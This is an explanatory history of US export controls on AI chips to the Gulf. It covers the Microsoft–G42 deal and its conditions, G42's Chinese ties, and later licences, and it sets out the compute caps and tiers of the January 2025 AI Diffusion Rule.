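# The Biden administration's approach to Gulf compute: the Microsoft–G42 deal and the AI Diffusion Rule

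## How US chip controls reached the Gulf, 2022–2023

Between 2023 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration had to decide how many advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips the Gulf Arab states could buy from American companies, and on what terms. It first brokered a single deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide regulation that capped the computing power most countries could import. The government never enforced the caps, and it repealed most of the rule in November 2026. Both the deal and the rule grew out of export controls that Washington first wrote for China and extended to the Gulf only in 2023.

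### Chips, clusters and licences

These chips multiply and add numbers very fast. An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Running the model means multiplying an input by those weights and adding up the products, many billions of times for a single sentence of output. Training, which produces the weights, uses the same arithmetic on a far larger scale. The computer works through an enormous body of text or images and corrects the weights a little at each step. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most AI developers wanted in 2023, performs thousands of these multiplications in parallel. Nvidia advertised it as up to nine times faster than its predecessor, the A100, at training large language models, and up to thirty times faster at running them.

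A single chip is far too slow to train a large model. The largest models of 2023 took roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so one chip would need about 320 years, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their peak, partly because the chips must keep exchanging partial results, so the wiring between them matters almost as much as their number. Each H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, according to specifications compiled by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes many chips, but they need not be as closely connected.

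For a government that wants to limit who can build the most capable models, the size of a cluster matters far more than a few individual chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, used much the same reasoning in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the regulation that brought the Gulf under the chip controls. BIS asked industry about exempting chips that could work together in sets of up to 256 but exchange only about one gigabyte a second with anything outside the set.

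BIS works mainly through export licences, which give a seller permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. The seller first checks whether the item is on the control list, and then whether the destination, buyer or intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies and can approve it, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The regulations tell reviewers whether to start from a "presumption of approval", which means granting the licence unless they find a reason against it, or a "presumption of denial", which means refusing it unless the applicant can justify an approval. A buyer who later wants to ship the chip to another controlled destination also needs permission. The rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, so an Nvidia chip fabricated in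 Taiwan can require a US licence.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its power. Since October 2023 BIS has measured this as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so that 2 × MacTOPS is usually just the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. For the H100 at 16 bits:

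989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The BIS formula counts only "dense" calculations, in which the chip does not skip over zeros in the data. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes skipping, and using it would double the TPP. An H100's TPP is more than three times the main licensing threshold of 4,800. Analysts often express larger amounts of computing power in H100-equivalents, and ten thousand of them come to about 158 million TPP.

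### From China to the Gulf

On 7 October 2022 BIS released controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips and computers containing them. Its stated purpose was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, because it reasoned that models trained on such chips can help to design weapons and speed up military decisions. Within a year BIS had found that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as useful for training as the restricted ones. It had also found that the controls required licences only for shipments to China and later Macau, while Chinese companies were also buying and using chips elsewhere.

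The first public sign that US chip controls would affect the Middle East came in an Nvidia filing dated 28 August 2023. The filing, reported by Fox Business, disclosed a new licensing requirement for some A100 and H100 products going to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason for the requirement. AGBI, a Gulf business news outlet, noted that US officials had justified their 2022 requirement by citing the risk of chips reaching military users in China.

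In its October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the wider requirement from China and Macau to all destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. BIS uses these groups for many kinds of export controls. D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The A groups contain allies and other partners with easier access to controlled goods. The rule covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they were on the missile list. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already placed both there, along with Qatar and Oman. The UAE stayed on the list until 10 July 2026, when the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed it. Israel was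 also on the missile list but was exempt from the new requirement because it belonged to A:6.

So the boundary followed an existing proliferation list, and BIS justified it by a general concern about diversion to China. This was a crude way to sort countries by their AI risk, though a quick one. The licensing policy behind the boundary was more discriminating. Consider four buyers of an H100 in late 2023:

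- A German company in Germany generally needed no licence.
- An Emirati company in Abu Dhabi needed one, with a presumption of approval.
- A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi needed one, with a presumption of denial.
- The same Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needed one too, because a separate provision covered firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China wherever the chips were going.

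The rules let BIS review each large Gulf purchase of American chips and attach conditions, but did not formally bar sales. BIS expected the revised requirements to produce only about 200 additional licence applications a year. Sellers could still send a less powerful band of data-centre chips to the Gulf without a licence or prior notice. To stop buyers from assembling a larger number of small, efficient chips instead, BIS added a second test, performance density, which divides a chip's TPP by the area of its advanced circuitry. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell into the stricter category if its density reached 5.92.

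The extension responded to two concerns, diversion and remote access, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the other. Diversion means moving controlled chips from an approved buyer or location to an unapproved one. A distributor in Dubai might order servers for a local customer but ship them to Shenzhen. Remote access means using chips in a data centre over a network, without possessing them. A developer in Shenzhen could rent a cluster in Dubai, train a model there and download the weights. An inspector counting the chips would not detect this, because none would be missing.

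BIS cited both diversion and remote access. It wanted to obstruct transshipment through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China, and it pointed to public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. Licences for physical shipments address diversion directly. The headquarters test addresses one form of remote access, in which a Chinese company owns the foreign data centre. It does not cover an Emirati- or American-owned data centre that rents capacity to a Chinese customer, because no chip is shipped when computing time is rented. BIS only asked cloud companies for comments on such rentals, including on whether they should have to verify their customers' identities. Until it had an answer, officials' most direct way to control who used a Gulf cluster was to write conditions into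 the licence for its chips.

The controls had little commercial effect on Nvidia at first. Fortune (2023) reported in November that China and the other areas under the controls had brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The company expected sales there to fall significantly, but it expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for this. Demand for its chips exceeded supply, so other customers would buy any H100 that could not go to Abu Dhabi. The same shortage made a delayed licence a bigger problem for the Gulf governments.

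### What the Gulf states wanted

Saudi Arabia and the UAE had put AI at the centre of their national development plans, as Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley write in the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024). For the UAE, AI was a way to build an industry that could replace oil income. That required large numbers of chips, and the best came from American companies.

The Gulf states had a good deal to offer in exchange. Their sovereign wealth funds could pay for data centres and invest in American AI companies at a scale few private investors could match. They had abundant gas and sunlight for electricity, and their governments could assign land and power connections quickly, while developers in the United States often waited years for both. Dent and Rumley described the resulting dilemma for Washington as a choice between the risk that sensitive technology might leak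 and the risk that an overprotective policy might push the Gulf towards suppliers from America's adversaries.

### G42 and its Chinese connections

In the UAE, these questions mostly concerned one company, G42 (Group 42), founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, according to *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023). He is also the UAE president's brother, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and head of an $853 billion sovereign wealth fund. G42's investors include Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Most of the American debate about G42 is influenced by the difficulty of separating the company from the Emirati state.

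By late 2023 G42's business included a $10 billion technology investment fund, an Arabic language model, a health-care company and a genome-sequencing programme. Its subsidiary Presight AI sold surveillance technology to police forces. G42 had also signed agreements with the American companies Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI, and had a $100 million deal with the Californian chipmaker Cerebras to build a supercomputer.

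Much of G42's Chinese business was public. *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation, is the fullest account. In 2020 G42 worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI to distribute Covid-19 tests, and with the state-owned drug maker Sinopharm on a vaccine trial. In 2021 China's foreign minister announced that G42 and Sinopharm would produce the vaccine in Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg News reported that G42 had bought $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. The link to Huawei, the telecommunications company under US sanctions, is partly on the record. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had earlier run Pegasus, a firm that signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017 to develop surveillance technology for police. The Wire China found from corporate records that Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015,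 with Xiao as its executive director. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, acknowledged a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware", but did not name the supplier.

American officials told Mazzetti and Wong that Huawei had helped build G42's underlying infrastructure, and that the CIA and other agencies had warned about the company in classified reports. The officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, and that its dealings could give Beijing the genetic data of millions of Americans. The CIA had also written a profile of Xiao, who had given up US citizenship for Emirati citizenship, but its conclusions are unclear. The officials mostly spoke anonymously about documents that nobody outside government could check, and their fears about what might happen do not establish that G42 had diverted any chips.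 Still, the administration took the possibility seriously. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House in June 2023, and over the following months US officials pressed the company to cut its Chinese ties and mentioned the prospect of sanctions.

Xiao first responded publicly two days after the article appeared, when he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that he had not finished reading it. He said that G42 kept its partners' data safe but, in Gordon's account, conceded that the company could not control data or models in the same way once its clients had them. Fortune (2023) reported that in December G42 announced it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers.

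This did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), who wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024 to request an investigation. He asked whether G42 and thirteen subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only under special licence requirements. For any that did not, he wanted reasons by 2 February. The letter raised both concerns behind the October rule. Gallagher argued that American hardware at G42 was at risk of diversion to affiliates in China, and that Huawei might obtain both advanced hardware and cloud computing services through partners like G42.

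In the letter, Gallagher went further than the newspaper had, alleging that G42 worked extensively with China's military and intelligence services. His evidence is uneven. He cited documents that the committee had reviewed, but did not publish with the letter, to support the claim that Xiao belonged to a network of companies that materially supported Chinese "military-civil fusion". Other passages rely on association, such as joint research projects, shared posts at an Abu Dhabi university and appearances at the same conferences. This evidence may justify the investigation Gallagher asked for, but it is weak proof of illegal transfers.

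EnterpriseAM's *G42 caught in crossfire of US-China trade war* reported that G42 "categorically denied" having ties to the Chinese government. The company did not deny having had Chinese business partners, and called such partnerships standard practice among global technology companies. Al Kaissi had already told the *New York Times* that G42's operations complied fully with US regulations.

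## The Microsoft–G42 deal of 2024 and what became of its conditions

G42 promised to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers as part of a deal with Washington. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company secretly agreed with the Biden administration in 2023, after talks with the Commerce Department, to turn away from China. In exchange, G42 expected secure access to American technology, above all Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, so outsiders cannot check whether what it did matched what it agreed to.

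### Huawei hardware and Chinese shareholdings

Fortune reported that Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. The fullest account of the equipment's removal is in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its four authors visited the UAE in late 2024 with a group of American policy scholars. G42 told them that it was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, although a representative conceded that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said that their staff had been inside G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed. Both companies stood to gain from this account, but it is specific, and American staff witnessed at least part of the removal.

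The sale of G42's Chinese shares is much less convincing, because the shares remained under the control of G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the company had given up its stakes in ByteDance and in xFusion and Honor, two firms Huawei once owned. In February 2024 its investment arm, 42XFund, told the *Financial Times* that it had sold all its investments in China. Five months later Bloomberg reported that an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle called Lunate had taken over management of the fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, which Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, is the majority owner of International Holding Company and the parent of G42.

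China had often retaliated when other countries removed its equipment, yet it made no public complaint about G42. The CSIS paper suggested that this could point to a quiet understanding between the Chinese and Emirati governments. It also questioned whether other Emirati companies were breaking with China at all. The state-owned telecommunications company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 that covered work on its data centres. The Emirati company also owned 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they were decoupling from China in AI while keeping their broader economic ties.

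### The April 2024 terms

Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, whose size it did not give, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and offer its Arabic language model, Jais, there. Much of the investment would return to Microsoft as G42 paid for Azure. The companies would also support a $1 billion fund for developers in the UAE and the region, and would sell services together across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa.

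Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped broker the deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). Describing the choice she had put to the Emiratis, she said that in emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". According to Alper and Bing's *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (2024), she also told the *New York Times* that the deal did not authorise any transfer of AI models or processors to G42. Chips and model weights were left to a second phase, which had no fixed date and became the subject of most of the later argument.

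### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

The security conditions were in a separate document, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is between two companies, Microsoft and G42, which drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gave assurances to its own government. When the companies signed it, no agreement between the two countries covered transfers of this kind.

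The agreement's text is not known to be public. Outsiders know about it from Microsoft's published statements and from interviews that Smith and other executives gave for Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). In a November 2025 statement, Microsoft listed the subjects the agreement covers but quoted none of its clauses.

| Subject | What is known | Basis |
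|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology | Microsoft's statement; executives' interviews with Reuters |
| Limits on use | G42 may not let Chinese firms train AI models with the technology | Executives' interviews with Reuters |
| Security and data | Both companies must meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security and data protection | Microsoft's statement |
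| Changes in the law | G42 must follow US regulations as they evolve | Executives' interviews with Reuters |
| Chips and model weights | Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area with restricted entry | Smith's interview with Reuters; an option in May 2024, not a settled term |
| Enforcement | Microsoft can impose financial penalties and pursue them through arbitration in London | Microsoft's account to Reuters |

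The vault was meant to protect model weights while they were in use. A company can encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and anyone with deep enough access to the machine at that moment could copy them. Smith thought promising methods for keeping weights encrypted during use were at least a year away. Until then, Microsoft would have to protect them by controlling who could get near the machines.

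London arbitration meant that Microsoft would not have to sue a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser in the UAE's own courts, and could seize G42's assets in many other countries. But it left enforcement to Microsoft, which was G42's shareholder, supplier and business partner and had a good deal to lose from a public quarrel. The US government had more power over chips, because it could refuse an export licence, but no American regulation in 2024 restricted the export of AI model weights. Smith called the arrangements with the Commerce Department "informal", and added that with Raimondo one knew "pretty clearly" whether she approved of something.

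### The case for the deal and the objections in Congress

Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended the deal at the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2024. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that he called it a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei. Gulf governments were convinced that AI would become very powerful and wanted the best technology. Washington wanted infrastructure it could trust in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence, and Microsoft was an alternative to Huawei.

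The leading critics in Congress accepted part of this. In a letter of 10 July 2024 to Jake Sullivan, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), the Republican chairmen Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar supported the aim of limiting Chinese influence and acknowledged that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology in the first phase. They objected to starting the second phase without "significantly more robust" safeguards. They wanted the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese party, state and military, and to see the results before any technology, services or research went to G42. They also asked for general rules on who could receive chips and model weights.

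McCaul and Moolenaar wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active links to Chinese entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They named none of these entities and referred mainly to Gallagher's January letter. Their more recent evidence was a trip to Beijing by the UAE's president, who had discussed AI cooperation there, according to Chinese state media. A committee aide also told reporters of concerns about earlier connections between G42 staff and DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that Reuters had investigated for espionage. The House Select Committee on China's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) said the deal could be "very positive for America" but could also open a back door for China.

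The replies were polite and general, and none addressed the request for an intelligence assessment. A National Security Council spokesperson told Bloomberg (2024) that the administration was in regular dialogue with Congress, and Microsoft said that US national security would remain a principal priority. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador, pointed to "substantial progress" with Washington on securing critical technologies. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the Assurance Agreement and had changed it in response. McCaul had complained in May that the executive branch had not given Congress a full briefing, which is compatible with Microsoft's account. Within the administration, some Pentagon officials did not believe that G42 would fully separate from China, and officials had spent months slowing down licences for H100s bound for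 the region.

### The first licence

The government approved the first known chip shipment under the partnership in September 2024, according to one source in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), published that December. The chips were for a facility in the UAE that Microsoft itself would operate. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries, anyone on the Entity List and anyone under Treasury sanctions. The ban extended to people physically in China, the Chinese government, and employees of any organisation headquartered there. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

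This last condition dealt with remote access, but the reported terms include nothing about running finished models for the same people. Raimondo's department gave the licence to an American operator, so the chips entered the UAE but stayed under the control of a company it could punish under American law if something went wrong.

Microsoft later said that its licences from the Biden years had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, in a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000, a little under a third of an H100's. If Microsoft based its conversion on peak speed, it had about 6,800 H100-equivalents, or 107 million TPP. According to CSIS, G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times the data-centre capacity in its agreement with Microsoft, alone or with other partners.

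### The May 2025 framework and G42's own chips

The Trump administration was willing to sell to G42 directly. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced what the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls an AI acceleration partnership. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes preliminary terms under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and would build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. In the same week, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the UAE's chip imports. The 2023 licence requirement remained, however, and Fortune (2025) reported that the security conditions for the new sales were still unclear.

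American operators were again the first to receive approval. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time as Nvidia GB300s, under what Microsoft called updated and stringent safeguards. By October the department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Meanwhile, G42 was trying to reassure Washington about its security. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* noted that this was difficult because the company's procedures already met industry standards and it had few improvements left to offer.

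On 19 November the department authorised G42 to buy 35,000 GB300s. Each has roughly eight times the peak 16-bit speed of an A100, so by that measure G42's authorisation was more than four times as large as Microsoft's in September. It was about a third of G42's yearly share under the May framework. The chips were for projects such as Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI on the new campus. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found that only a "first batch" of unstated size had arrived by then.

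The licence came less than a month after the most serious allegation yet about G42's past. On 25 October the *Financial Times* had reported that US agencies gathered intelligence in 2022 suggesting that G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of China, identified the technology as flight software. Middle East Eye added that it extended the missiles' range. Both relied on the *Financial Times* report, whose sources described intelligence that nobody outside government could examine. The alleged transfer took place before G42's break with China, so it does not show that the break failed. If the allegation is true, though, G42's earlier relationship with Huawei was more serious than the server purchases the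 company had acknowledged.

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, described a monitoring system that G42 had agreed to build. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, the system would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of US export rules. Helberg also testified that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its ties to China. The Senate Democrats objected that G42 was helping to set the standards by which Washington would judge it. A working monitoring system would be better evidence than a promise, but neither its results nor the due diligence is public.

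### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Democrats also objected to the 2025 approvals because of money that had gone to the president's family. The Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, where Senator Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat, set out the case in *American National Security for Sale*. Four days before Trump's inauguration, entities associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million upfront, and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, reportedly received at least $31 million. Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 MGX, an investment firm under Tahnoon's control, used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The Democrats listed ten later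 decisions that favoured the UAE, including G42's chip licence, and wrote that these decisions raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

Helberg rejected this argument at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wanted to export AI chips. His answer is plausible for the November licence, since the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, at the same time. It is weaker for July 2026, when the UAE received terms that neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel had. The order of events cannot establish a motive either way, and no authority has found that anyone acted improperly.

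### Licence-free access and the April 2027 deadline

The rule that took the UAE off the missile list on 10 July 2026 also ended G42's need to apply for a licence for each shipment. BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, but it exempted shipments whose recipient and end users are all Emirati government agencies or companies on an approved list. The list includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, along with their subsidiaries. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days.

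In the Federal Register notice, BIS justified the change by pointing to the UAE's value as a partner. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the country's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls, which an American officer stationed there helps to monitor. These reasons concern the country, and BIS published no findings about G42's compliance or its Chinese ties.

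Just Security's analysis was sharply critical. The limits on remote use by Chinese customers had been conditions of the export licences, so without licences they no longer applied. BIS kept its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users, but these are poorly suited to stopping an ordinary Chinese company from renting computing time. The Assurance Agreement is a private contract that does not depend on a licence, so its ban on training by Chinese firms should still bind G42. But as Microsoft's executives described it, the ban covers Microsoft's technology, so it may not reach clusters that G42 fills with chips it buys directly from Nvidia.

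G42's exemption is also temporary, expiring on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects G42 and Core42 either to "become U.S. companies" by that date or to apply again. The rule does not define a US company. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42, and in July the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

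By September 2026 the discussions had gone further, and G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a TNW report citing Bloomberg. Another option was to set up a new entity in the United States. No final decision had been made, and G42 declined to comment. BIS created the exemption by regulation and can withdraw it the same way, whoever owns the company, so TNW went too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a temporary permission into something like a property right. A sale would, however, give Washington more oversight of G42 than any earlier arrangement has. It would also require Sheikh Tahnoon to give up majority ownership of a company that the Emirati government regards as a national champion.

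## What the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required

In July 2024, the Republican chairmen McCaul and Moolenaar wrote to the White House about G42 and asked for general rules on who could receive American chips and model weights. BIS was already studying the question with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. It issued a limited measure that September and the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before Biden left office.

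### The 2024 programme for data centres

A validated end user is a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance, so that sellers can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in China and India, and its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it to data centres. Operators could apply from any country not under a US arms embargo, according to Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024). Sellers could then ship to an approved centre if the goods and the buyer's name and address matched the centre's entry on a BIS list. A committee of officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce ran the programme, according to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*.

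An approved operator in Abu Dhabi could have replaced a long series of licence applications with one. Until the AI Diffusion Rule, a German operator in Germany had little reason to apply for approval, because it generally needed no licence.

### A worldwide licence requirement and three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, meaning those above the stricter of the 2023 thresholds, to any country. The Bureau eased this requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, commonly known as Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

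Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company headquartered in Tier 1 could buy chips for a data centre in Tier 1 without a licence, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The company had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to file this certificate with BIS only if the buyer received 253 million TPP or more, about 16,000 H100s.

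Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged. License applications faced a presumption of denial, which also covered foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Tier 3.

Tier 2 covered every country that was neither on the Tier 1 list nor under an arms embargo. It included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as well as Israel, India, Poland and Switzerland.

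Eligibility for the Tier 1 exception depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located. G42 could not have used the exception for a data centre in France, because its ultimate parent was in Abu Dhabi.

BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply and data-centre operators until 15 January 2026 to meet the most demanding security standards. A decision by GAO, the congressional audit office, confirms these dates. But chips counted towards the limits from January 2025, so buyers could not avoid them by ordering early.

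### Small orders and the country cap

A Tier 2 buyer that wanted a modest number of chips could use an exception for "low processing performance", which covered up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per calendar year. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. It also had to obtain a certificate that the buyer had not used up its allowance, and notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. BIS applied the limit jointly to all companies with the same ultimate parent, so G42 could not have increased its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

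For larger purchases the seller had to apply for a licence, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap. The default cap was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The cap would have allowed about 158,000 of the older A100s. The limit was the same for every Tier 2 country, whatever its size or wealth. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it, nor did chips that had since failed, been lost or left the country. Each application needed a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, which made it harder to reserve part of the cap for a project that might never be built. BIS promised to publish running totals. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications.

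A government could have its cap doubled, to as much as 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. The regulation included a list for countries that had given these assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the rule.

BIS wrote that the licensing policy would let Tier 2 buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But a country that put its whole cap of 50,000 H100s into one well-connected cluster could have trained a model using 10^26 operations, the point at which BIS considered a model advanced enough to control. At their 16-bit peak, the chips can perform about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second and would reach that total in about 23 days. At 40 per cent of peak, they would need about two months. The cap would have kept the country behind the frontier only if the frontier moved beyond models of that size, or if several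 buyers divided the chips.

Two further exceptions mattered less to the Gulf. The first let companies outside Tier 3 receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train AI models with them. These chips did not count towards any cap. Firms controlled by a foreign government could not use this exception. It is one of the few parts BIS kept when it repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The second let sellers send powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, to Tier 1 and Tier 2 buyers without a licence. Sellers of such chips to China still had to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead.

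### National validated end users

A company that wanted a large cluster in a Tier 2 country could apply to become a "national" validated end user. If BIS approved, the company could receive chips without individual licences, up to a limit that rose over time. It needed a separate approval, and had a separate limit, for each country where it wanted to build.

| Period | Most TPP a company could have installed in one country | H100-equivalents |
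|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
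| 2027, whole year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figures are running totals, so a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the following quarter. They all convert to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS set them in H100s first. BIS aimed to keep each company about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

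These chips did not count towards the country cap, and several companies could hold the status in one country, so the UAE had no fixed overall limit. Three approved companies could together have had 300,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, six times the default cap. The cap mainly restricted buyers that could not or would not go through vetting, and BIS wrote that it wanted the caps to encourage companies to seek approval.

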